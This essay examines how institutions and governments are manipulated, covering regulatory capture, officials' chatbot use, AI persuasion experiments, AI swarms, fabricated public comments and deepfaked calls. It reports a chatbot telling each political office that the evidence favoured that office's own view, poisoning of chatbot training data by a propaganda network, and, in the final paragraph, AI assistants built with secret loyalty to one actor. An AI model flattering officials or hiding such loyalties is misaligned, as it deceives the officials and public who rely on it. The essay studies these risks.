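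Slupska worries about this because she thinks electoral interference does real harm to collective attention. A student who intends to finish an essay can fail because her phone keeps distracting her, even if nobody persuades her that essays are bad. Similarly, an electorate that intends to choose a government by deliberation can fail because leaks and scandals crowd out everything else. To avoid giving governments a right to control what people attend to, she says the right belongs to the electorate, not the state. But she leaves open whether a state may block intrusions on the electorate's behalf. An electorate can't run a cyber-defence agency, so in practice officials would protect it, and some of them would be candidates in the next election.

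A Georgian law illustrates the danger. In May 2024 Georgia's parliament overrode the president's veto of a law on the transparency of foreign influence. The law required media outlets and non-profit organisations that got more than a fifth of their income from abroad to register as "pursuing the interests of a foreign power" or face heavy fines. The government said that citizens deserved to know who was funding them. The Venice Commission, a body of constitutional lawyers that advises European governments, recommended repealing the law because it would stigmatise and silence such groups.

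Hungary's parliament passed a law in December 2023 to set up a Sovereignty Protection Office, which could investigate foreign-funded activities that might influence voters. The office could demand information and publish damaging reports, but it could not impose fines. In 2024 it investigated Transparency International's Hungarian branch, which campaigns against corruption, and the investigative news site Átlátszó. The European Commission took Hungary to the EU's Court of Justice that year, arguing that the law violated rights such as privacy and freedom of expression and association.

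Both governments could point to a real interest, since foreign states do sometimes pay local groups to mislead voters. But foreign funding is poor evidence of manipulation. A group that uses a foreign grant to publish accurate figures on public contracts makes the state's decisions harder to manipulate. Britain's registration scheme, which began in July 2025, has a better test for political influence work. People generally have to register if a foreign power directs them to do it, and funding alone doesn't count as direction. The scheme still relies on officials to apply the test fairly.

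The theories that support this interest give rulers little justification for suppressing opposition. Wendt includes control over the choice of government in a society's autonomy, so a ruler who stops his opponents from campaigning takes away some of the autonomy he claims to defend. Beitz would give an unjust regime no right of autonomy. Even Walzer, who would protect many dictatorships from invasion, says that individuals have a right to political and civil liberty against their own officials.

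A law really meant to protect a state's control of its decisions would also apply to the hidden domestic money that rulers often depend on. It would require the transport ministry's consultant to declare the shipping firm's payments wherever the firm was based, and the ruling party to declare its large donors.

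## Do courts, agencies and companies have the same interest?

A state answers to no higher body, but most institutions get their powers from someone else. Parliaments set up regulators, constitutions give courts their jurisdiction, and shareholders elect directors. Each has a mandate, a power that someone gave it for a purpose, usually with rules about how to use it.

### An interest held for someone else

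Suppose parliament gave the transport ministry the power to license ports and required a panel to decide after reading the safety records. Anyone who manipulates the panel uses parliament's power without its permission. On this argument, the ministry has an interest in unmanipulated decisions because it looks after a power that belongs to others, much as a trustee has an interest in protecting other people's money from theft.

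The argument accounts better for benevolent manipulation than the precondition argument did. Suppose you ask your sister to manage your savings while you are abroad, and a neighbour tricks her into buying better shares than she would have chosen. You come home richer, but you can still object that you never put the neighbour in charge. Similarly, the harbour master whose forged figures led to a safer port took over a decision that parliament had given to the panel.

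An agency has no interest in being protected from legitimate direction by those it answers to. If your sister manages your savings and you tell her to sell some shares, she can't complain that you are interfering with her control of your money. Similarly, if parliament openly rewrites a ministry's statute to put port revenue before safety, dockworkers may have a complaint, but the ministry has lost nothing it was entitled to keep. The same is usually true even of an independent central bank. If the law forbids ministers to tell the bank what interest rate to set, the bank can object when a minister does so, but it can't object on the same grounds if parliament repeals the law.

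Direction is legitimate only if it comes through the proper channel. In 1987 five US senators met federal regulators who were examining a savings bank controlled by Charles Keating, a contributor to their campaigns. The regulators answered to Congress, but Congress directs agencies through laws, budgets and hearings, and five senators could not act on its behalf. The political theorist Dennis Thompson made this episode his main example of how an institution can go wrong without bribery. In *Theories of Institutional Corruption* (2018), he calls the intervention improper, although senators are supposed to help their constituents.

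A derived interest is also no stronger than the authority it comes from, so a dictator's secret police have no such claim against people who lie to them.

### A court, a regulator and a company

Courts, regulators and companies differ in who may direct them, and so in who has to leave their decisions alone.

| | Who may direct its decisions | Who owes it non-interference |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Nobody, in a pending case, except a higher court on appeal | Everyone, including the government and the legislature |
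| Regulator | The legislature by statute, and ministers as far as the statute allows | The firms it regulates, individual politicians and other outsiders |
| Company | Shareholders, by voting under the company's rules | Directors and advisers with private interests; outsiders owe it honesty but may compete with it |

A court has the strongest protection because its job is to apply the law even against those who made it. A legislature can normally change the law, but it shouldn't tell judges who wins a case. The two can be hard to tell apart. In 1992 a Californian, Barbara Smiley, sued Citibank for charging late fees that she said state law prohibited. During the case, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, proposed a rule that treated late fees as interest, so that only the law of South Dakota, where Citibank had put its credit card business, applied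 to them. Kwak (2014) recounts in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* that the Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and ruled for Citibank, although it recognised that the litigation seemed to have prompted the rule. Nobody deceived the judges, so if the regulator wronged the court at all, it did so by using its power to interpret banking law to settle one lawsuit.

A company's protection from manipulation is weaker than a court's because its owners can give it up. If all the shareholders of a solvent company agree to let an astrologer choose its products, the astrologer takes nothing from anyone. Two litigants can't agree to let an astrologer write the court's judgment, because the public also has an interest in what courts say the law is.

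### Institutional corruption

A mandated institution can drift from its mandate without anyone deceiving or threatening it. Thompson calls one form of this drift "institutional corruption", as distinct from individual corruption such as bribery. A bribed official gains something personal and provides a particular favour in exchange. In institutional corruption, the official gains something useful for the job, such as campaign money, and the giver gets access more than any particular decision. The practice is corrupt if it tends to subvert the institution's legitimate procedures, whatever the motives of the people involved. Studies have generally found no significant correlation between contributions and how members of Congress vote, but they have found that large contributors get more access.

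In *Institutional Corruption Defined*, the law professor Lawrence Lessig (2013) describes institutional corruption as a systematic, often lawful influence that others use to divert an institution from its purpose or make it less able to achieve it. He compares the corrupted institution to a compass with a magnet beside it. Money is the most common example of such influence, but he thinks ideology could corrupt a court without any payment. This would affect only cases that raised ideological questions, so most of the court's work might look normal.

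Lessig's account of Congress emphasises dependence, since members are supposed to depend on the people alone but also depend on the few who fund their campaigns. Thompson objects that this misses the lobbyist who travels with a politician, gives no money and still gets more of a hearing than other citizens. He also prefers to define corruption by procedures instead of purposes, because people disagree about what an institution is for and need an uncorrupted procedure to settle the disagreement.

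Seumas Miller, another theorist whom Thompson discusses, thinks corruption typically requires someone who knew or should have known what they were doing. If decades of underfunding slowly made a court worse and nobody noticed, he would call that "corrosion" rather than corruption. Thompson thinks Miller's requirement fits campaign finance badly, because honest politicians have to raise money to do their jobs.

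Institutional corruption and manipulation therefore overlap only partly. A senator who takes a donor's call may know what the donor wants and why. The consultant's doctored briefing manipulated the panel, but it was a single act, not a regular practice on which the ministry relied. Calling something institutional corruption also doesn't settle whether it was wrong. Lessig says the *Washington Post* "corrupted" Richard Nixon's presidency in his sense, by making it less effective and less trusted, and that the paper was right to do so.

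### Regulatory capture

An industry's control of its regulator is usually called capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) define it as a process that consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's interests, through the industry's own intent and action. Proving capture therefore requires an account of the public interest that could turn out to be wrong, and evidence that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, that the industry sought this shift, and that the industry plausibly caused a good part of it.

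Few accusations meet this standard. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because the Commission would increasingly take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have often quoted his letter as proof that the railways had captured the Commission, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it only records what one interested observer expected. Showing that an industry benefits from a rule does not prove capture either, since almost any rule benefits somebody.

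They also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation or a completely new regime, from weak capture, which reduces the benefits of regulation without cancelling them. The distinction matters because critics often cite capture as a reason to abolish an agency. A food inspectorate that is too lenient with large meatpackers may still prevent many poisonings.

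The public interest is the hardest part of the definition to apply. On ProMarket, Carpenter suggests looking for it in statutes that Congress passed, the president signed and the courts upheld when challenged. On this approach, capture is a departure from the agency's mandate, and researchers can look for it without first agreeing on what is good for the public.

### How a regulator can come to agree with an industry

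An industry may not need bribes or threats to influence a regulator. Kwak uses the term "cultural capture" for influence through the regulator's sense of identity, respect for status and personal relationships.

Suppose an official at a banking agency has to decide whether late fees count as interest, and finds both sides' arguments plausible. The bank's lawyer went to the official's law school and used to work at the agency, so he sees her as a colleague and trusts her figures. Wall Street is glamorous and famous economists support the bank's position, so agreeing with the bank feels sophisticated. He will see the lawyer again next month, and perhaps when they pick up their children from school, but he may never meet anyone who has struggled to pay a late fee. He sides with the bank and sincerely believes this will make credit cheaper for everyone.

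Kwak supports each step with research from psychology and economics. People in experiments give more money to members of their own group even when the experimenters formed the groups at random. In one study, supermarket cashiers' productivity depended on how productive the colleagues immediately behind them were, who could see them work, unless their shifts seldom overlapped. Financial regulators had similar contacts with the industry. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of financial regulatory agencies registered as lobbyists. In early 2011 the chair of the US derivatives regulator estimated that at least 90% of its 475 recent meetings had been with larger institutions or corporations.

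None of this shows that cultural capture changed a particular rule. An official may favour banks because he likes their lawyers, because he read the economics and found it convincing, or both. In *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), Kwak says that the hard part was distinguishing cultural capture from "plain old ideology". In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), he fully concedes that cultural capture is difficult to prove, because regulatory decisions always have more than enough causes to explain them.

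Whether cultural capture is manipulation depends on how it came about. If a bank hires an official's old friend to visit him because he will believe her without checking, the bank exploits his trust in the way Renzo's account describes. On Klenk's account, too, the bank manipulates him if it doesn't care whether her visits give him any reason to agree. But if the friendship and shared outlook simply come from living in the same suburb, there may be no manipulator. The official's judgement is no better in that case, so agencies have good reason to worry about cultural capture even when nobody is to blame for it.

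It also matters whether the influence reaches the whole agency or only one official. If only one official is influenced, a consumer advocate in the same agency might challenge that official's figures. Before Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, no US agency's main task was to protect consumers of financial services, so perhaps few regulators had such a colleague. Organisations should guard against manipulation, so an agency whose staff all come from one industry and expect to return to it is partly responsible for any manipulation it fails to notice.

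### Capture of AI regulation

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI regulation is especially prone to capture by the regulated companies because the technology changes quickly, those companies know more about it than officials do, and a few of them hold most of the resources. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that universities, health care, lawyers and media companies could also try to sway a central regulator, because AI threatens their economic interests.

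One suspected method is information capture, a term used by the law professor Wendy Wagner. American agencies have to consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule, so a well-resourced group can overwhelm officials with technical material that only it has the staff to master. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of this in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. It uses a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, then compares types of commenter.

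Comments from governments, universities, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length, and universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Tran and colleagues see little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

That conclusion is reasonable but narrow. Businesses submitted more of the comments than any other group, and comparing comments at equal length doesn't show who sent the most material. The researchers also left out reports and articles attached to the comments, which probably contain much of the bulk that Wagner worries about. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited legal sources at more than three times the businesses' rate, so firms may leave that work to the associations. Tran and colleagues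 acknowledge that the industry has large advantages in the media, lobbying and congressional testimony, which their data don't cover.

They also suggest that businesses may attempt a form of capture by mostly citing their own research, but the figures don't support this well. About 16% of the research that businesses cited was their own, compared with 40% for universities. When businesses did cite themselves, however, 64% of the papers had not yet passed peer review, compared with 39% for universities.

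### Where lobbying ends and manipulation begins

Regulators can't avoid this kind of influence by refusing to talk to companies. *Making Good Financial Regulation* (2021) points out that rule-makers need the industry's input to write sensible rules. Petitions, lobbying, expert advice and public comments normally give an institution something it is supposed to weigh. A parliament can use a petition with 10,000 signatures to estimate how many people care about a hospital, and forged signatures distort that estimate.

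Legitimate influence can be one-sided. A barrister may stress the strong points of her client's case, because the judge knows her role and will hear from the other side. The port consultant was not entitled to do the same, because the ministry thought he was summarising the evidence for its benefit. This suggests that lobbyists should at least have to disclose whom they work for.

Disclosure would have exposed the consultant, and it matters in AI policy too. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticises a 2024 article that called for science- and evidence-based AI policy, because five of its seventeen authors had industry affiliations that it didn't disclose. A policymaker who knew about those affiliations might have read the article differently. But the shipping firm in Bought Chair hid nothing from the panel and still bought control of the vote. Judging influence by whether it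 was disclosed can also condemn honest influence. A frightened employee who anonymously sends the ministry her firm's real accident records improves the ministry's decision.

Another test is whether opponents can see what someone told the institution and reply to it. Public comments have this advantage over private meetings. However, a reply achieves little if officials have already made up their minds. In 2003 the regulator from the Smiley case proposed to exempt national banks from more state laws. It received over 2,700 letters, and most of those that weren't form letters opposed the plan. According to Kwak, it made some changes but kept its position on the main issue. That doesn't prove capture, but the openness of the process doesn't rule it out either. The right to reply also does little to help an opponent faced with 5,000 pages of technical appendices, and software that writes comments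 makes it easier to flood an agency with material. The test is also too strict. A drug company that privately gives a regulator a true account of its secret manufacturing process manipulates nobody, although its rivals can't reply.

One could instead require equal access. According to Thompson, the political theorist Mark Warren holds that people should have opportunities to affect a decision in proportion to their stake in it. A regulator that holds nine in ten of its meetings with large companies probably fails this test, but so does a health ministry that talks to virologists every day of an epidemic and hardly ever to bus drivers, who may have more at stake. Equal access also doesn't rule out manipulation, since a court can give both sides the same time while one of them relies on forged documents.

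These tests are useful safeguards, but none of them defines manipulation. For an institution with a mandate, it seems better to ask whether those who gave the mandate could accept the influence if they knew how it worked. Emanuela Ceva and Maria Paola Ferretti propose something similar for corruption. As Thompson describes their view, corruption is the use of an office for an agenda that its holder could not publicly justify under the office's mandate. A parliament could accept the whistleblower's records and the virologists' advice, but not a bought agenda, a forged document or a rule that an official approved because he liked the lawyer.

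This question has no clear answer when the mandate is vague, such as a law that requires an agency to keep banks safe and credit cheap. Asking it also assumes that whoever gave the mandate was free of the same influence. If legislators depend on an industry's money and write the statute it wants, an agency can follow its mandate and still do what the industry intended.

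## What is known about AI's influence on officials and government processes?

The transport ministry could now ask a chatbot to summarise the bids for its port, and the shipping firm could use software to send the ministry ten thousand letters from local residents. Researchers and journalists have documented similar uses of AI in real governments. To assess their findings, we have to distinguish use, influence and manipulation. An official who asks a chatbot for a summary has used AI. The AI has influenced a decision only if it changed what was decided, and that can happen without manipulation.

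In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, voted unanimously to stop charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. The councillor who had proposed the ordinance then revealed that ChatGPT had written it. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, an essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security, mentions a 2023 Brazilian law as the first written entirely by AI. ChatGPT clearly influenced the wording, but the councillor had chosen the aim, and the council might well have passed a version he had written himself. If anyone misled the council, it was the councillor, who didn't disclose ChatGPT's role until after the vote.

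### What officials use AI for

Judges and legislative staff use AI too. Schneier on Security describes a Colombian judge who used it to help make a ruling in 2023 and an American appeals judge, Kevin Newsom, who has consulted it about the plain meaning of words in statutes. A judge may have no duty to disclose such use. By about the end of 2024, a fifth of legislative staff in US states reported using AI and another two fifths were considering it.

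*Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* (April 2026), by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, is the main source of evidence on Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Officials in these countries use chatbots to research subjects, summarise documents and suggest ideas. Redbox, a tool the British government built for its staff, had over 6,000 users and handled 30,000 messages a week in summer 2025. By October the government was retiring it, partly because commercial products had become freely available. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said he had tried an AI tool on a pensions bill and found its suggestions, which included specific wording, astonishing. He gave no details of the tool, and it isn't clear whether any of its wording went into the bill.

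All three governments publish registers of the AI tools they have built or bought, but the registers do not show what officials ask the tools or what they do with the answers. Freedom of information requests have revealed little more. *New Scientist* obtained seven questions that Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT, including which podcasts he should appear on and why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. The government rejected later requests for longer lists as "vexatious". AlgorithmWatch asked for the prompts of Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, and his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister. Wildberger has told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often uses them for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless he uses chatbots only outside his ministerial work.

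New York State's first inventory of its own AI use has similar gaps. Only 13 of roughly 100 agencies reported uses that could directly affect the public, according to New York Focus' *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026), and several well-known programmes were missing. Tech Policy Press' *State AI rollouts are outrunning their own governance* reports that the state is meanwhile extending an assistant based on Google's Gemini from a trial with 1,200 employees to its whole workforce of more than 100,000. The US federal government is also experimenting with using AI to help write regulations. Former officials warn in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) that courts may overturn the resulting rules.

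Many government chatbots do routine work, so widespread use of AI does not show that it shapes decisions. *Researchers Examine How AI Chatbots Are Shaping Government Operations* (Parker, 2026) summarises Tzuhao Chen and Mila Gasco-Hernandez's interviews with officials from 22 US state agencies. The agencies mostly used chatbots to answer routine questions from the public. Some then received fewer calls and emails, while others found that people contacted them in other ways. More consistently, agencies learned from the chat records which words people used and what they couldn't find, and some rewrote their websites. This influence on government is fairly benign. Most of the projects were recent, so the interviews offer little evidence about long-term effects. They also offer little evidence about how officials reach their own decisions.

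### Answers that depend on who is asking

AlgorithmWatch also tested language models on prompts that officials might write. In one test, a policy analyst preparing a hearing in the German parliament asks for replies to two emails. In the first, the office of Saskia Esken, a politician of the centre-left SPD, supports strong AI regulation to stop large firms entrenching their power. In the second, Merz's office worries that sweeping regulation would favour firms that can afford legal teams. Both offices ask which position the evidence most strongly supports. The model wrote to Esken's office that the evidence favoured strong regulation and to Merz's office that it favoured caution, both times with medium confidence.

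This would be a serious fault in a civil servant, but it is hard to tell from this test what caused it. The model was told to be as helpful as possible to each recipient, and both recipients wanted help with their testimony. Each sender also stated a view in the email, so the model may have responded to that view rather than to the politician's name. In either case, an official who reveals her opinion when asking a question may get an answer that presents that opinion as a finding.

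Another test changed only the source of an argument. The model rated the strength of a case for nuclear power in Switzerland on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.78 when the prompt attributed the argument to an economic institute at the university ETH Zurich, and 0.58 when it named the Swiss Energy Foundation, which campaigns against nuclear power. The explanation in the model's output was that such a group was unlikely to take this position. That is a reason to doubt the attribution but not the argument, and many people would be more impressed by an argument that had persuaded an opponent.

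These tests were small, and AlgorithmWatch had to invent the prompts because it couldn't get enough real ones. Similar changes sometimes made no difference. No official took part, so the tests indicate what a chatbot might tell an official but not whether the official would believe it.

AlgorithmWatch is more worried about the effect on whole organisations. If six officials put similar questions to the same chatbot, they may get similar answers and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. A minister who reads their six briefings can't tell that they all came from one source. Government guidelines usually require a human to review what AI produces, but a reviewer who checks each briefing for errors may find none, because the problem is what all six leave out.

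### How civil servants weigh advice from software

People sometimes accept a machine's advice uncritically, a tendency called automation bias. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for it in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2022. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert and decided whether to follow it. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, and this was also true in the third experiment, where the participants were 1,345 civil servants.

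In the second experiment, 904 other participants were more willing to follow advice when it matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. Swarup (2025), in *Agency in the Age of AI*, lists this selective use of advice as an unintended harm of AI. The civil servants did not show the same pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that they were wary after a recent scandal, in which Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm when they wrongly accused parents of childcare benefit fraud.

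These results are only partly reassuring, because someone who trusts an algorithm as much as a human expert may still trust it too much. The participants also received a single prediction, whereas a chatbot can write pages of argument and answer objections.

### Persuasion in conversation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on AI's persuasiveness with 6,923 people recruited online. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told the participants whether they were writing to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

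AI systems shifted opinion by about 13 points more than the control conversations did. Every kind of human persuader did worse:

| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best online workers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
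| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had every encouragement. They included four world champions, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before their second attempt, they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. (Their last figure for AI's lead compares them with the AI in that second experiment.)

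When the researchers made the AI match the debaters' message length and speed, it no longer did better than the coached debaters. Normally its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while a debater wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under these limits, the AI also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, those who made more claims shifted opinion more. But the limits changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so the experiment doesn't prove that making fewer claims caused the AI to lose its advantage.

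Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and that participants could hardly tell when their conversation partner was making things up.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised about 21p more per person and the canvassers about 7p more.

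Most of these effects faded. The researchers surveyed the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. When the researchers offered participants in the charity experiment another £1, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much the participants gave.

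### Would it work on an official?

None of the experiments tested officials at work. Participants heard one side of an argument from a stranger and had nobody to ask about it. A civil servant on the port panel can ask a colleague to check the AI's 37 claims, wait a week, and hear from a rival bidder, though the rival might use the same AI. Officials also tend to know more about their subject than the participants did, and AI's lead over human persuaders was slightly smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less).

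Someone who wants to change a committee's decision must also persuade the right members. An average shift of 13 points on an opinion scale may not change any votes if the members whose opinions shifted were already on the winning side. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that a lobbyist who has known an official for years may be more persuasive than any of the strangers in these experiments.

However, the fading effect offers little protection if the official signs a contract in the first week. Many officials have no staff, and a town councillor may read about twenty agenda items alone the evening before a meeting. An AI that supplies so many claims, some of them false, could do to her what the consultant did to the port panel, and she would have less time to find out. The experiments therefore give us reason to worry most about small bodies that decide quickly after hearing one side.

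### Swarms of AI agents

It is hard to get people to argue with a stranger for 14 minutes without paying them, but the malicious AI swarms that Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn about in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* don't need such long conversations. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they say, adapt to people's responses, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms. One person might use thousands of invented characters to join online communities and make a fringe opinion look like the majority's. An official who uses social media to gauge public opinion could be fooled too.

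Schroeder and colleagues make clear that much of this is projection. They also report that when Russia's Internet Research Agency tried to influence Americans on Twitter in 2016, one per cent of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They argue that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, and that its reliance on human workers limited how much it could write and how fast it could adapt. AI removes those limits, but a shortage of writers doesn't explain why the posts reached so few people. A swarm that wrote a thousand times as much might still reach mostly the same one per cent, with little effect, unless it also got into communities that the Russians never reached. Schroeder and colleagues predict that swarms will do this by mapping social networks and tailoring messages to each group.

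Hackenburg and colleagues give a related reason for caution. Online messages vary far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are, so a mediocre argument read by millions may matter more than a brilliant one read by few.

Swarms could also affect governments without changing public opinion. They could harass a politician into resigning while appearing to be a spontaneous public outcry. Or they could put false claims into the data chatbots learn from. Schroeder and colleagues point to a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI developers' software will collect them. If this works, an official could get the network's claims from a chatbot without visiting any of its websites. It is unclear how much of this material has reached the chatbots that officials use.

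### Letters and comments

Fake public comments to government predate generative AI. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. The agency received about 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies* (2023) describes how firms working for the telecoms industry submitted comments in the names of invented and dead people. A college student used simple software to produce millions more opposing the repeal.

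Officials used to be able to spot campaigns of this kind by their repeated text, but a language model can make every letter different. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether legislators would notice by sending about 32,000 emails to some 7,000 US state legislators in 2020. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the rest. Legislators replied to GPT-3's emails only about two percentage points less often than to the students'. Current models write much better than GPT-3, so the gap may well have closed. But a reply is weak evidence of influence, since legislators' offices answer many letters that never affect a vote.

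Some recent campaigns have been simple enough to run without AI. In spring 2026 the US Department of Labor received more than 12,000 comments supporting a plan to expand private equity and cryptocurrency investments in Americans' retirement accounts. The comments followed five templates, and some carried the names of people who had died, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Busted Getting a Boost From Dead People*, which relays an investigation by Bloomberg.

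Until September 2026, people could fake public interest in a federal rule without writing any letters. The government's website for comments asked anyone who attached a file how many people or organisations it represented, and added their answer to the public total. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe raising the total for one proposal from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposal about federal grants when the real number was about 164,000. The agency that runs the site has since removed the question.

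Other campaigns recruit real people and write for them. In August 2026 a group called Neighbors for Strong Communities texted Californians about a lawsuit in which their attorney general, Rob Bonta, was trying to block Paramount's takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery. The group's website offered to help people write to him. In The Contrarian's *I Typed ‘Block the Merger.’ AI Revised it to ‘Drop Your Opposition.’*, an opponent of the takeover recounts typing a message that thanked Bonta for working to block it. The AI sent back a draft in her name that urged him to drop his opposition and described a painful search for work, which she had never mentioned. The group's co-founder calls the letters "AI-assisted" and says the software helps people tell their "real" stories. The website lets senders review a letter before it goes out, which gives some protection, but people in a hurry may not read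 it to the end. The opponent's account concerns a single draft, which she didn't send, so we can't tell how many letters misrepresented the people who signed them.

In federal rulemaking, the number of comments should matter less than press coverage suggests. Marcum and Paine, former federal officials who had to answer public comments, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) that the law doesn't require agencies to consider how many they receive. Agencies weigh the substance of the arguments. A thousand identical letters therefore add little to one, although a thousand different machine-written letters might each contain a point that somebody has to answer. Elected officials are more exposed to inflated numbers because they want to know how many voters care. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the constituents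 named in them hadn't sent any. If the commissioners hadn't replied, they might have counted those people as supporters of the pipeline.

### The vote on gas heaters

The strongest candidate for a decision changed by such a campaign is a June 2025 vote in Southern California. The board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people, voted 7–5 against rules to phase down gas heaters by charging manufacturers a fee. The agency had estimated that the rules would save about 2,500 lives. Before the vote, it received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten. The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026) traced the emails to CiviClick, which advertises itself as an AI-powered advocacy platform. The consultant who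 hired CiviClick, Matt Klink, is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the owner of the local gas utility.

The agency found suspicious language patterns and metadata but didn't conclude that AI was responsible for the emails, a spokesperson told Planning Magazine. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, denies that his company used AI to write them, though he won't explain how it produced them. Before his denial, early reports treated the case as settled. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reprinted the newspaper's first version under a headline claiming that AI wrote the emails and that they swayed the decision.

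There is better evidence that some of the emails were fake, whether or not AI wrote them. Takemura, in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, reports that the sender of one email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Several emails under different names came from the same CiviClick address. Agency staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Five answered, and three of them said they knew nothing about the emails. Clevinger suggests that they forgot. Five replies are too few to estimate what share of the 20,000 emails was fake, especially since people whose names were misused may be more likely to reply.

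Showing that the emails changed the result is harder still. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Klink said in a sponsored article that CiviClick had made "the ultimate difference", but consultants have a reason to exaggerate their success. The board also faced other pressure. Almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, a federal prosecutor threatened to challenge them in court, and about 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about the cost. One member who voted against the rules said that they would make household appliances more expensive, which she could have believed without reading the emails. The rules would have passed only if two of the seven members who rejected them had voted for them instead.

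California's legislature responded in August 2026 by passing a bill on AI in public comment. The bill bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person has contacted a government agency, and it lets agencies treat messages from AI differently from messages from humans (Los Angeles Times, *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment*, 2026). If Clevinger is telling the truth, the ban would not have applied to the campaign that prompted it.

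Another possible case is US officials' use of a chatbot to set tariffs. In April 2025 the US government announced tariffs on most of the world, and observers worked out the formula behind them. Several chatbots gave the same formula when people asked how to fix trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch suspects that officials got it from a chatbot, but calls the example "admittedly unprovable". The formula is simple enough for officials to have thought of it themselves. The chatbots' answers also included warnings that it was crude and risky, which an official who took the formula from one of them would have had to ignore.

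In neither case is there documentation that AI manipulation changed a government decision. This lack of documentation is weak evidence that it has never happened, because a successful deception may leave few traces and governments seldom release what officials ask chatbots. Even the air district, which suspected forgery and had the names of the supposed senders, got answers from only five of them.

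## Does AI influence count as manipulation of a government?

If somebody uses AI to deceive officials, accounts of how people and groups are manipulated apply almost unchanged. In September 2024 Ben Cardin, who chaired the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, took a video call from someone who used AI to look and sound like Dmytro Kuleba, until recently Ukraine's foreign minister. The caller pressed him on politically charged questions, such as whether he supported firing long-range missiles into Russia, and Cardin became suspicious and ended the call. The caller wanted a senator to believe something false, and AI only improved the disguise. If Cardin had given the caller what he wanted, the caller would clearly have manipulated Cardin. Whether he would also have manipulated the Senate depends on what Cardin could decide on its behalf.

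Deception can also be built into the AI tool itself. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that someone could build AI systems that appear to serve the law but are secretly loyal to one actor. If the shipping firm hid such a loyalty in the assistant that summarises port bids, the assistant would mislead officials throughout the ministry, as the consultant did.

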